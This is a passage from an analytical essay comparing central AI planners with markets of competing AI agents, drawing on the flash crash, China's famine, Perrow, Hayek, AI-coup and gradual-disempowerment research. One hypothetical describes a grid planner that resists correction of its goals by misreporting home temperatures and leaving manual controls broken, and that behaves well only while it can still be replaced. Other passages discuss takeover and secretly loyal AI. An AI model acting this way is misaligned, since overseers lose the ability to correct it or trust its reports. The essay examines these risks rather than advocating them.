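Some individual shares were hit harder. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so some sell orders found no serious buyer and were filled at a cent a share. Some buy orders were filled at $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but not those with smaller price moves, such as sales at half price.

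The crash in futures is a clear example of emergent failure, because no malfunctioning program caused it. The fund's program followed its instructions, and the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. Testing any one program on its own would probably have found nothing wrong.

One trader had also been deceiving the others. The CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who lived in Britain, of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with a plan to cancel them so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and in 2016 he admitted the CFTC's allegations. Hedgeweek reports that the court found his main program's orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all E-mini sell orders on display and were worth about $170 million to $200 million. He withdrew them at 2.40 Eastern time, just before the steepest part of the fall,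 so they can't have directly driven its last few minutes, though they may have helped to weaken the market.

### Agents that share a model

The programs in the flash crash had different owners and designs, and the failure spread because they traded with one another. In a monoculture, where agents share a model, they can fail together without any contact. If half a million household agents run on one model that misreads a weather warning, they all buy power at once. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) therefore treats a shared model as a common exposure that adding more agents does not reduce.

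One provider accounted for 80.5 per cent of the world's chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated what such concentration could mean if AI agents managed people's savings. The simulated agents invest in 20 American shares whose underlying returns come from real data for 1990 to 2022. Each agent forms an opinion of the shares that is partly common to all models, partly specific to its own model and partly based on its client's circumstances. It then adjusts the client's portfolio to fit that opinion, and its trades move prices.

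An automatic daily risk check can also make an agent sell. Half the agents have a *volatility target*, which cuts a client's shareholding when prices swing more widely than usual. An agent that aims for yearly swings of 10 per cent holds its full allocation of shares when it measures swings of 10 per cent, and half that when it measures 20. Three in ten agents have a loss rule that halves the shareholding once the client has lost 15 per cent. Both rules are sensible for a single client, but agents that measure volatility from the same prices with the same formula sell at about the same time. Their selling makes prices swing more, which can set off further sales.

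Kohli found that in the worst 1 per cent of five-day periods, the agents push the whole market down by at least 1.4 per cent if they manage 5 per cent of it, and by at least 2.2 per cent if they manage 15 per cent. Agents that check daily and trade immediately cause falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as an automated adviser that has the same opinions and kinds of rule but reviews each client once a month, on staggered dates.

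The agents' opinions are so highly correlated that, by the effective-number formula, they amount to about two independent investors, however many clients there are. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise that number only to 3.5, because different companies' models also resemble each other. But greater concentration among providers did not produce larger market-wide falls. An agent that comes to prefer one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money around within the market, whereas the risk rules take money out of it.

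Concentration matters much more when one provider fails. Kohli gave some agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. The market fell by 1.05 per cent when this affected only a provider serving 80 per cent of the agents, and by 0.19 per cent when it affected only one of ten equal providers. When it affected every provider, the market fell by between 1.2 and 1.3 per cent, whether it had one dominant provider or ten equal ones. Having many providers limits the damage from a fault or a hacker at one company, but not from false news that affects every model.

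### Remedies that work on rules

Kohli then tried several remedies on a market in which agents manage 5 per cent of the money.

| Change to the simulated market | Effect on the worst market-wide falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% (±5) |
| Advice that depends much more on the client | +6% (±3) |
| Large random variations in agents' opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
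| Different risk settings for different clients | −52% (±6) |
| A cap on agents' trading when it gets heavy | −35% (±4) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

The random variations also caused enough pointless trading to leave clients worse off by the equivalent of 2.3 per cent a year. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients. The part of the remedy that helps most depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst falls by 65 per cent, while slower trading cut them by 19 per cent. When every agent used a loss rule, slower trading cut them by 34 per cent, and varying the settings made no clear difference.

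Kohli still recommends a variety of models to prevent agents from crowding into the same few shares, but the simulations give little support for this. Spreading clients evenly over more providers reduced the rush of money between shares by 5 per cent (±3) when agents acted boldly on their opinions, and made no clear difference otherwise. More personal advice reduced it more, by 10 to 15 per cent.

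Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market and found that the agents did the most damage in fast crashes. In early 2020 the 20 shares fell by 40 per cent, and the agents deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedy, they deepened it by 2.5 points, though the uncertainty was slightly larger than the estimate. In the slower crisis of 2008, the agents sold early and bought again as markets calmed down, so the lowest point was slightly higher than it would have been without them.

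These results all come from a simulation in which agents follow fixed rules and do not run on language models. The finding that rules matter more than models partly reflects that design. A real agent might read an alarming headline and decide to sell everything, and copies of it might decide the same. The simulation also has no independent investors who spot a bargain and buy, or who anticipate the agents' sales and sell first.

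Still, the remedies point to a weakness of separate ownership. A single manager of all these portfolios would know how much it was about to sell and could spread out the orders. A company that manages a tenth of them sees only its own orders. If it sells slowly while the others sell fast, its clients get the worst prices, so somebody would have to make all the companies slow down together.

### China's famine of 1959 to 1961

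An authority that sees the totals can still do enormous harm if the totals are out of date. Between 16.5 and 45 million people died in the Chinese countryside from 1959 to 1961, after harvests fell and the government took a large share of the grain. In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) calculated from official statistics that the rural population still had about 2,330 calories per person per day after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest. They estimated that about 800 were needed to prevent deaths from starvation, averaged over adults and children, using assumptions chosen to err on the high side. The countryside as a whole had enough grain, so some places must have had far less than others.

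They explain this by how the government set its demands. It aimed to take whatever a region produced beyond what the inhabitants needed to eat and to sow the next year, so it took a larger share from more productive regions. It also fixed the amounts in advance. Officials often needed over a year to verify a harvest, and in practice the government based its targets on harvests from two or more years earlier.

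A hypothetical example shows why this combination was so dangerous. Two regions have equal populations, and each needs 75 tonnes of grain to avoid starvation. The government expects them to harvest 200 and 120 tonnes, and plans to leave 100 tonnes in each. Both harvests then turn out 15 per cent smaller than expected.

| | Fertile region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 200 | 120 |
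| Fixed amount taken | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 170 | 102 |
| Left to eat | 70 | 82 |

The two regions together have 152 tonnes and need 150, yet people starve in the fertile one. If the government had taken the planned *shares* of the actual harvest, half in one region and a sixth in the other, each region would have kept 85 tonnes and the cities would have received 102 instead of 120.

The data fit this pattern. Across 19 provinces, death rates in ordinary years had no clear relation to grain production per person, but during the famine they were higher in more productive provinces. Officials had exaggerated harvests at the time, so Meng and colleagues estimated each one from weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and production in other years. They also checked 511 counties, for which no death records exist, by counting survivors in the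 1990 census. Counties with good growing conditions had unusually few survivors born around the time of the famine.

The more productive provinces were, if anything, less eager to follow Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, so political zeal is unlikely to explain the pattern. Meng and colleagues roughly estimate that inflexible procurement accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths. That leaves more than half to other causes, such as the policies that had reduced the harvest.

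People can also starve in market economies. Amartya Sen showed that in the Bengal famine of 1943, rural labourers in the worst-hit areas could not afford food from places that had a surplus. When markets fail in this way, deaths should occur where harvests are poor, but that was not the pattern in China's famine. Meng and colleagues estimate that more than 60 per cent of the twentieth century's famine deaths were in economies without markets.

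### How one wrong estimate reaches everyone

About seven men on the Standing Committee in Beijing made nearly all the decisions about grain. They set a target for each province, which divided it among its prefectures, which divided theirs among counties. When the committee overestimated, officials demanded too much grain from villages all over the country. The committee was what engineers call a *single point of failure*, a part whose failure causes everything that depends on it to fail.

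Grain merchants also misjudge harvests, but if their mistakes are independent, many of them cancel out. If each forecast is typically off by 10 per cent, the average of 100 independent forecasts will typically be off by 1 per cent. A planner with a single forecast will typically be off by 10 per cent, and so will 100 merchants whose agents all use the same forecasting model. A planner can reduce its errors by commissioning many forecasts if it lets them differ.

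China's planners had removed the usual protections against their own mistakes. They banned private grain stores and private trade and stopped peasants from moving away, so a village whose target was too high could not eat last year's grain, buy its neighbour's or leave. When the government finally relaxed some of these rules in the summer of 1960, families could grow sweet potatoes for themselves again, and officials sometimes ignored black-market trade between regions. In 1961 the government ended the famine by drawing 30 million tonnes of grain from its reserves and sending grain to the countryside. A central authority can thus act on a large scale once it accepts that something is wrong.

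The delay was partly because information arrived slowly and partly because the leaders did not believe it. A political purge in 1957 had removed many statisticians. Mao cut the Standing Committee's meetings from twice a week to six a year. At a conference in Lushan in July 1959, the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned of the danger of famine, months before that year's procurement. Other leaders doubted that harvests had fallen at all, or blamed any shortage on villages that had not enforced collective farming strictly enough.

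Their distrust was partly rational. Local leaders had often understated harvests to keep more grain, and overstated them when they wanted a promotion. If Beijing had lowered its demands whenever a village reported a bad harvest, many more villages would have reported one. Meng and colleagues suggest that fixed targets partly served to protect the government from such false claims. But fixed targets also meant that the government ignored true reports of bad harvests. Soviet planners had similarly handled exaggerated requests by cutting every order by a set percentage.

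An AI planner could learn of a failed harvest much sooner, because satellites and sensors could show it within days and a village could not easily falsify their data. It would be harder to guarantee that the planner acts on the evidence. If its operators had told it that their farming policy raises yields, it might attribute low readings to faulty sensors or hidden grain. In a market, a merchant who refuses to believe in a shortage loses money to one who believes in it, so at least somebody gains by acting early.

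### Teams of agents with and without a coordinator

The flash crash and the famine differ in too many ways for a fair comparison of markets with planning. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares central and separate arrangements of AI agents on identical tasks. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested 260 combinations of model, task type and arrangement. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models have since overtaken them. Each arrangement had the same computing budget, so each agent in a team had less to use than an agent working alone.

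In one arrangement, several agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In another, a coordinating agent divided up the job, checked the results and combined them. In the third, the agents debated each other without a coordinator. The fourth had a coordinator, but the other agents also messaged each other directly.

| Arrangement | Error amplification | Average success rate |
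|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, no checking | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Agents that debate | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator and direct messages | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues estimated the amplification figures from the text that agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The figure of 17 for separate agents does not mean that they failed 17 times as often as a single agent. The difference in failure rates was much smaller, and makes a weaker case for central control than the amplification figures seem to. Separate agents failed on 63 per cent of tasks and a single agent on 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. With a coordinator, the ratio was almost exactly 1.

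Amplification also did not significantly predict performance in Kim and colleagues' statistical model once they accounted for other features of each arrangement (*p* = 0.658). It seemed to matter more on tasks that a single agent already did well (*p* = 0.022), but that result was not significant after correction for the number of effects they tested. The statistical model was also poorly suited to detecting an effect, because each of the five arrangements had only one amplification figure for all six types of task, and the arrangements differed in many other ways.

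The type of task made a far bigger difference. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the company's operations. On a planning task in Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Separate agents scored 70.0 per cent lower, and a team with a coordinator scored 50.3 per cent lower. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and crafted the wall. The team assigned one member to research the recipe, which any of them could look up instantly, and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see.

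Checking seems to have mattered more than hierarchy. The agents that debated had no coordinator, yet they had the highest average success rate, though only by about a percentage point. The worst arrangement was the only one in which no agent checked answers before they went into the final result. A market can have such checks when buyers inspect what they have ordered, but an agent that accepts the first offer it receives does little inspecting.

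The experiment also can't show how a market would have performed, because all the agents in a team worked towards one goal and none of them owned anything, charged a price or gained from another's mistake. In effect, Kim and colleagues compared five ways to organise agents working for a single planner. Their results suggest that a planner should use a coordinator for work that divides into parts, and a single agent for work in which each step depends on the last. A market might handle mistakes better than these teams because a careless supplier can lose its customers. It might also handle them worse, because a supplier may have a reason to hide a mistake.

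### Perrow's dilemma

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that no kind of control was right for some systems. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, he classified systems by two properties. A system is *tightly coupled* if one event quickly leads to the next and there is little slack, such as spare time or stock, to interrupt the sequence. It is *complex* if its parts can affect each other in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators can't immediately see.

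A tightly coupled system needs central control. When a dam is about to overflow, the staff must carry out a prepared plan at once, with no time to work out their own responses. A complex system needs local discretion, because when a machine behaves in a way the manual does not cover, the people next to it are most likely to find out why, and they must be free to depart from the manual. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but has so much slack that a mistake in one department rarely harms another. A nuclear power station is both tightly coupled and complex, so its operators must follow orders without question and also think for themselves. Perrow concluded that no organisation could reliably do both, and that society should give up nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons.

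Chinese farming in 1959 was loosely coupled by nature. Several months passed between the autumn harvest and the worst of the deaths, long enough for villages to trade grain or for an official to change a target. The government tightened the coupling by banning private stores and trade, and it kept central control over problems that people could see only locally. The 2010 futures market was both complex and tightly coupled. Nobody had foreseen how the fund's program would interact with the high-frequency traders, or had time to work it out while prices were falling.

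The imagined region's grid could easily end up in the same position. It is already tightly coupled, because supply has to match demand every second. Half a million agents reacting to each other's bids would make it more complex. A central planner would remove the bidding, but it could add other complexity if its forecasts changed people's behaviour, which then changed its forecasts.

AI might weaken the dilemma, because Perrow had human operators in mind. A planner that can examine every transformer within a second doesn't have to choose between a quick response and a close look. But if its model of the grid were wrong, it would apply the same wrong response everywhere before an engineer on site could object. Local agents could respond just as fast, but their separate repairs might interfere with each other. Slack helps under either system. If the hospital has a battery that lasts six hours,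 its engineers have that long to find the fault.

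## Losing human control to a central planner

A hospital's backup battery can give engineers time to find a fault in the central planner, but this helps only if they can still overrule it. People could lose that power if the planner pursued goals that nobody wants and resisted correction, or if it faithfully obeyed a small group that nobody else could remove. Aligning the planner better with its operators would reduce the first risk, but it would also make the planner more useful to such a group.

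The phrase "human control" can hide this difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that a government can gain control at its people's expense, and that several parties can lose control at the same time. Central planning does not automatically lead to either outcome. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power alone does not show that people will be permanently disempowered. Anyone who predicts this has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

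### A planner with the wrong goals

Suppose the region's operators tell the planner to minimise hours of blackout. It does this well, so over several years they also let it control the substations, schedule the repair crews and order spare parts. Then a doctor notices that it has been preventing blackouts partly by keeping thousands of old people's homes at 14 degrees. Its objective doesn't include keeping homes warm. When the operators try to add that, the planner can predict that the change would lead to more blackouts. Its only objective is still to minimise them, so it has a reason to prevent the change, perhaps by reporting that the homes are warmer than they are or by leaving the manual controls broken.

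This danger comes from a planner that makes long-term plans and can work out that its own settings affect them. Software that only works out tonight's schedule has no reason to influence next year's objective. A long-term planner of this kind would also have a reason to behave well for as long as its operators could replace it, so years of good service would be weak evidence about what it would do later.

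Neighbouring regions could still send engineers and take in people who leave, and their warmer homes would show that something was wrong. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) considers a world without neighbours. A *singleton* is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level, can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, and effectively controls the main features of its territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be one. A singleton need not be a central planner, since it might enforce a few basic rules and leave the economy to markets. But a planner that ran the whole world's economy and could defeat any challenge would be a singleton.

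Bostrom lists several things that limit the damage when one country among many adopts a ruinous economic system. Other countries may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign technology gradually arrives, and the example of richer societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of these would limit the damage from a bad singleton, because there would be no societies outside it.

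A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these outside correctives can matter. Suppose each of many countries has a 1 per cent chance each year of falling under a ruinous system, and a country under such a system has a 10 per cent chance each year of getting out. In the long run, about 9 per cent of countries will be under a ruinous system at any time. A single world system with the same 1 per cent annual risk and no way out has a 63 per cent chance of becoming ruinous within a century, and it would then stay ruinous for everyone.

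However, a singleton might be much less likely than a country to go wrong after it is set up. Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton permanently stable by preventing any internal challenge, and they would protect a good singleton as well as a bad one. Most of the risk would then lie in how people set it up. They would be unable to correct an error in its goals later, because the singleton could block the correction as it could any other internal challenge.

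Correcting the planner could also become impossible much earlier, without any mind control. If nobody in the region can run the grid by hand any more, switching off the planner would cut power to the hospital. The operators would still have the switch, but using it would cause too much harm.

### A planner that obeys a few people

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek worried most about a central authority whose staff obeyed it. He argued that there are no purely economic ends, because people want money for the sake of other things. An authority therefore couldn't direct "only" economic matters and leave people free in the rest of life, as some planners of the time promised. A woman who loses a tenth of her income can give up whatever matters least to her. If a planner allocates her heating, travel and housing directly, it makes that choice for her. Since there is never enough for every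 purpose, whoever controls all the means has to decide which ends people may pursue.

This can happen without malice. Suppose a church, a newspaper and a football club all need heating on a cold evening, and the region's planner can supply only two. The planner has to rank the three, and putting the newspaper last is a judgement about the value of newspapers. A market might also leave the newspaper without heating, but only because the others had bid more, and its editor could look for another supplier or burn wood.

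Hayek thought the planner's power over work was even more important than its power over consumption. To carry out a plan, the planner has to control who enters each trade, what each trade pays, or both. Someone who badly wants a job but lacks the standard qualifications can no longer get a start by accepting lower pay. One of the epigraphs in *The Road to Serfdom* is Leon Trotsky's remark that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation".

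Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* that a state planning the economy gains a new power that nobody has in a competitive society, and doesn't merely take over power that rich owners already have. A millionaire can dismiss an employee but can't stop every other firm from hiring her. This argument depends on other firms competing for her work, so a market reduced to a few cooperating companies would protect her much less.

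AI weakens one part of Hayek's argument and strengthens another. He expected planners to sort people into a few interchangeable categories, because the task would otherwise be unmanageable. An AI planner could keep a separate record for each person and accommodate someone who prefers irregular hours. But it could also slightly reduce one journalist's electricity every evening and give a plausible technical reason each time. Hayek thought earlier governments left people fairly free partly because they lacked the means to impose more than general directions, and AI would give a planner those means.

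He also expected parliaments to lose control. Members who disagree about aims can't agree on an alternative plan, and officials can defend any part members dislike by saying the whole plan depends on it. Parliament then does little more than choose the people who hold nearly absolute power. An AI planner could weaken the officials' argument by quickly working out a hundred alternative plans and showing the trade-offs of each, but it could not make the members agree on one.

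Hayek's claim that planning leads to dictatorship is weaker than his account of the power planning creates. Britain nationalised its coal mines and railways in the late 1940s, and the government responsible lost an election in 1951 and left office. But Britain never planned its whole economy, and most people could still find an employer other than the state.

Even a dictator needs officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of many people. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A small group could also keep for itself the systems best at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

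The imagined region's governor could use loyal AI systems in several steps:

1. She replaces the grid's dispatchers and clerks with AI agents that take orders from her office. This is lawful and saves money.
2. The people who might have leaked or refused an improper order have now left, so nobody inside the system can expose her.
3. She tells the planner to favour towns that support her. A judge rules against her, but the agents ignore the ruling and no remaining employee knows how to carry it out.

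Correction became impossible when the dispatchers left, before the governor had done anything illegal, so a court that waited for an offence would be too late.

In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Roger Myerson (2026), who won a Nobel Prize for work on mechanism design, gives an economic reason to expect such staff to disappear even if nobody is planning a coup. He divides workers into "networkers", who could work from home during the Covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Nineteenth-century motors replaced muscles, and electric communications created more work for people who process information. Myerson thinks this produced a large, literate middle class that may have helped democracy to spread. AI can replace networkers, which would make large organisations cheaper to administer and let fewer people direct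 them. Myerson fears that this could undermine political institutions unless societies strengthen their local foundations.

Myerson acknowledges that this is an informed guess, and AI could create new networking jobs as well as remove old ones. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) similarly treats the collapse of democratic institutions under a radically concentrated economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also thinks AI might bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

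A coup could also lead to a planner with the wrong goals. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it to carry out the coup and can't easily use people to keep it in check. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If the AI instead hands power to the person who gave the orders, everyone else still loses control, though the outcome is some evidence that alignment works.

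### Safety arguments for a single planner

Competition can also make AI more dangerous, and a single planner could prevent some of that danger. Suppose two companies sell rival AI controllers for the region's grid, and each has a new version ready. Six months of testing would cut the chance of a serious accident from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident would cost the region €1 billion, but a company can lose no more than the €100 million it owns. Skipping the tests therefore adds €90 million to the region's expected losses but only €9 million to the company's. A company will skip the tests if running them would lose it customers worth €20 million to its rival.

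A single planner has no rival. If waiting costs it only €5 million in delayed savings, it will run the tests without anyone having to make it virtuous, even if it too counts only the first €100 million of damage. Bostrom makes the same argument about arms races between countries, which are expensive even without war and could lead to a war that causes extinction. He adds that a singleton set up by agreement might share the benefits of a new technology more fairly than one imposed by the winner of the race.

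A single central system is also easier to inspect. Auditors could spend all their time on one system instead of dividing it among a hundred companies' systems, and guards could protect one set of files. If inspectors found a dangerous flaw, they could have it fixed everywhere without persuading each owner. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges that a world of many AI systems could put civilisation-threatening tools in many hands and trap everyone in situations that no one can escape alone. But it points out that many companies and users together test AI systems more widely than one organisation usually does, and so may be harder for a deceptive system to fool.

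A single planner also gives people one party to hold responsible. If a planner causes a blackout, everyone knows whose system failed, whereas the owners of half a million agents can blame one another. This only helps if somebody has the power to question the responsible party, and evidence from existing systems suggests that often nobody does. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six AI systems in countries ranging from the United States to China. It found that fragmented systems spread accountability so thinly that abuses could become entrenched, but that centralised systems under executive authorities, particularly in security and military institutions, often faced no formal oversight.

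The strongest safety argument for central planning is that a single authority can pause development. If researchers discover that the next version of an AI system might resist correction, a sole developer can stop work on it, whereas a developer with rivals may expect one of them to continue. A planner already running an economy is harder to pause, because homes need heat every night. A region could keep an older version running, but that works only if the older version doesn't have the same fault.

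Creating a single authority could itself be dangerous, because rival countries that expect one project to gain permanent supremacy may attack it before it does. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* mentions this risk, and Bostrom also warns against trying to create such an authority by force while opponents are still powerful.

### One AGI project or several

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated 2025) weighs these arguments in the most detail, though it is about who should build AI rather than who should run an economy with it. It compares a single project in the West with several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can.

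Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps only slightly. Regulation could also slow a race, and competitors sometimes push each other towards safety by scrutinising rival systems or publishing safety research. The effect on racing with China is unclear. Pooling all the computing power might give the United States a bigger lead and so more time to pause later, but China might centralise in response, and a single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive.

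Forethought is also unsure whether a single project would be more secure. Thieves would have fewer security systems to attack, and the government would probably help more, but the project would be a more attractive target. If it grew large enough, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rivals with the expertise to expose wrongdoing would disappear, the project would probably work more closely with the government, and it would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. The project could still let many companies adapt and sell its models, but its leaders could more easily reverse that policy because the project would not need it to survive. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would be "probably net bad" for this reason, though it calls the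 overall answer very unclear.

That guess depends partly on how likely AI systems are to seize power for themselves. Forethought's researchers put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent and say that they haven't modelled the trade-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add 3 percentage points to the risk of a permanent human dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, centralising removes 2 points of risk and adds 3, so it is a mistake. If it starts at 40 per cent, centralising removes 8 points and adds 3, so it is worthwhile. People who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about centralisation because they estimate the takeover risk differently.

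Some of these considerations apply to running an economy more than others. Domestic racing does apply, as the companies that skip their tests show. Racing with China mostly doesn't, because a country gains no decisive lead by being the first to schedule its furnaces with AI, although it might want faster growth to pay for weapons. Sabotage is a bigger security concern than theft of the AI model, because an intruder who takes over the planner controls the region's electricity, while one who steals the model gains a copy of it. The planner's equipment also has to be defended at every substation.

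Concentration of power is a greater risk with a central planner than with a central AGI project. An AGI project sells its services to an economy that other people own, so they can refuse to buy or withhold resources the project needs. A planner already controls those resources. Forethought's remedy of letting many companies adapt and sell the central project's models would also be harder to apply, because if those companies could set their own prices and choose their own customers, the region would no longer have a central planner.

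Forethought concludes that the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects. One of its better versions of centralisation would limit the project to initial training and safety testing. The equivalent planner in a planned economy would control little more than the main power line.

### What could keep a planner correctable

Forethought asks what would stop a central project from ignoring the checks on it once it had enormous power. A central planner is hard to check even before that point, because the people who have to enforce the checks depend on the planner for a living.

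*Divided authority* could mean that one body sets the planner's objective, another runs the planner, and a third audits it and can switch it off. But if the planner allocates the auditors' salaries, homes and computing power, its operators can reward a lenient audit. Hayek thought a free society should not guarantee particular people's incomes, except those of judges, because their independence matters so much. The planner's auditors would need guaranteed incomes too, and their own electricity supply. They would also need to know that the region could manage without the planner, which the region could demonstrate by running the grid by hand for a day every winter.

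Elections can replace operators who misuse the planner, but they can't remove a planner that has the wrong goals and ignores whoever wins. They also require an opposition, which needs meeting rooms, computers and people willing to risk their jobs. AI might make opposition easier. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that citizens could use AI agents to compare politicians' claims with the evidence and with their past statements. He contrasts this with a scenario closer to George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state uses the technology to watch its citizens. If the planner decides how much computing time each household's agent gets, citizens could check politicians' claims this way only if the planner allowed it.

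An opposition could start in local government. In the Becker Friedman Institute's *A Conversation with Roger Myerson* (2025), Myerson argues that local democracy is what holds democracies together. Part of the reason, according to his earlier work, is that local office lets politicians build a record of governing well, so voters have credible alternatives to the national leaders. A mayor with her own tax revenue and a municipal power station could build such a record, but one whose whole budget came from the planner could do so only while the planner's operators tolerated her.

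Appeals work best for individual mistakes, such as a planner's failure to record that a household has medical equipment. A court needs a rule to apply, and it has none if the planner can justify any decision as part of the best overall plan. Hayek argued that limits on power, not its democratic source, prevent it from being arbitrary. A useful limit might be that no home may fall below 16 degrees while any data centre is rendering films, since a judge could check the home's temperature with a thermometer.

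People must also be able to appeal without fearing for their heating or food. Hayek accepted that a society as rich as his could guarantee everyone basic food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom. A legal guarantee would not be enough under a central planner, because whoever controls deliveries can break it. A battery in each home and a stock of food in each town would let people hold out while a court heard their case. Chinese villages had no such reserves during the famine of 1959 to 1961.

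The right to leave protects even people who never use it. Hayek observed that many bad situations are bearable as long as people know they could escape. When people leave, operators also get a sign of failure that they can't easily falsify and a reason to treat those who remain better. But a planner can leave the border open and still trap people by paying them in credits that nobody abroad accepts. Hayek regarded government control of foreign exchange as a decisive step towards totalitarianism because people who can't get foreign money can't travel or buy foreign books. To leave, the residents of the imagined region would need savings that the planner couldn't cancel and another region willing to take them in.

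## Losing human control to competing agents

People can lose control of a market even if no one takes it from them. Suppose that no governor in the imagined region plots a coup and no AI system resists correction, but each firm hands a little more of its work to AI agents every year because its competitors do the same. After thirty years the residents still vote, shop and own things, but perhaps nothing they do has much effect on what the region produces or how its government treats them.

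### How institutions come to need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without them. People influence these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, since firms need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think it is easy to overlook how much depends on being needed, because nobody has ever seen an economy that could do without people. They expect AI to remove this influence in several steps:

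1. AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most work, including management. Firms that keep people in charge lose business, so even owners who would rather keep their staff replace them.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. If people earn a smaller share they also spend a smaller share, and firms have less reason to make what they want.
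3. The state collects more of its taxes from AI companies' profits and less from wages, so it has less to gain from educating its citizens or listening to them.
4. AI systems take over much of policing, defence and administration. Fewer people are then in a position to refuse an order, and the state can more easily predict and prevent protests.
5. People get more of their news, advice and company from AI systems. In the past, ideas that badly harmed the people who held them tended to die out with those people. Ideas that AI systems pass on to each other would not have this limit.

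Suppose the region produces 100 units of output a year and pays 60 of them in wages. AI then triples output to 300, while wages fall to 30. If the government taxes the AI firms and gives residents another 60, they have 90, which is 50 per cent more than before. But their share of output has fallen from 60 to 30 per cent, and two-thirds of their income now depends on a government that no longer needs their work.

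Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*, in which people may live well but decide less and less. Under *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI firms outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. On a windless evening, for example, data centres that serve only other firms might buy the power that homes need for heating. The government's payments would protect people from this for as long as they continued, but would also make people more dependent on the state.

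Historical evidence gives this argument some support. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments that live on oil income instead of taxes often answer less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people do no paid work, yet elected governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. These examples show that voting can protect people whose work nobody needs, at least while the taxpayers, officials and soldiers around them are still human.

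In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who expect to lose their influence may organise against AI, and others may organise against them. Beliefs alone can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects conflict and sudden changes of direction, possibly before AI is capable of what people fear. This makes a smooth loss of human control less likely, but AI's opponents could still lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI companies to spend some of their growing profits on influencing laws and public opinion. Opposition is likely to work best early, while strikes can still halt production.

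### Firms that serve each other

Kulveit and colleagues do not say what an economy would produce if it no longer needed to please people. In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described one possibility in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, competing companies sell software that manages other firms, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, begin to trade mainly with each other. They become a "production web" that needs nothing from outside, and their human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

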